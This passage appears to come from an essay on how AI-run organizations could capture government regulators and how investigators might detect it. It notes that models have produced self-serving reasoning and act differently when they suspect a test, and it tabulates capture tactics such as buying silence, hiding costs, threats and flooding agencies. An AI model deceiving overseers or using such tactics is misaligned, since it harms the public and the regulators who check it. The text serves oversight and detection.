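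These experiments can go wrong. As the hacking incidents showed, a model's written reasoning can be self-serving, and a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. An organization that controls its own records could also delete them. Shapiro's idea of reversing the burden of proof is more attractive here than for ordinary firms, because an AI-run organization could keep complete records at little cost. A law could require it to keep them and let investigators presume wrongdoing if they were missing.

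Kulveit and colleagues stress that people could lose influence without any deliberate scheme by AI systems. Suppose 1,000 copies of a system each file one reasonable objection and together bring the agency to a halt, though no copy intended to. This would not be capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition unless whoever set the number of copies foresaw the result. The agency could limit the number of filings anyway, since it can protect its staff's time without proving intent.

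### What signs would capture leave?

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much AI takes part in lobbying, how complex legislation becomes and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Those measures could show growing influence, but not whether anyone had captured a particular agency. The signs in the next table are more specific, but they are inferences, and an investigator would have to rule out innocent explanations for each.

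| Mechanism | Observable sign | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying for favours | Many groups suddenly take the same position, and one organization pays for them all | The groups already agreed and needed funds |
| Raising rivals' costs | The organization opposes a cheaper rule that would protect the public equally well | It has evidence that the cheaper rule is less reliable |
| Buying silence | A damaging finding disappears from a draft after private contact, and the official later receives a benefit | New data corrected the finding; the benefit was unrelated |
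| Hiding costs | Audits keep finding lower costs than the organization reported | Costs fell after it filed; the auditors used different accounting rules |
| Flooding an agency with evidence | Filings grow much faster than the complexity of the rule | Lawyers fear losing the right to appeal |
| Threats | Officials drop cases soon after personal complaints or lawsuits against them | The cases were weak, or the complaints were justified |
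| Revolving door | Lenient officials get jobs more often than equally skilled strict ones | They wanted those jobs more |
| Cultural capture | Staff find the same argument more convincing under the organization's name | It has been right more often in the past |
| False alarms | Complaints about strict officials multiply, and few of them prove valid | Complaining became easier for everyone |
| Choosing a milder regulator | The organization moves before an expected penalty, and its rating improves | Its business changed, and the new regulator knows that business better |

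Carpenter and Moss compare such evidence to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father's murder. The quarrel makes the son a suspect but isn't enough to convict him. Several signs together are more persuasive only if one innocent cause couldn't have produced them all. Cheap AI, for example, would increase both filings and complaints at every agency, even if nobody was trying to capture one. An investigator could compare decisions in which the organization has a large stake with similar ones in which it has none. If filings and complaints rise equally in both, cheap AI is the likely explanation. If they rise mainly where the organization has a large stake, and officials there also become more lenient, the investigator has good reason to demand the organization's records.
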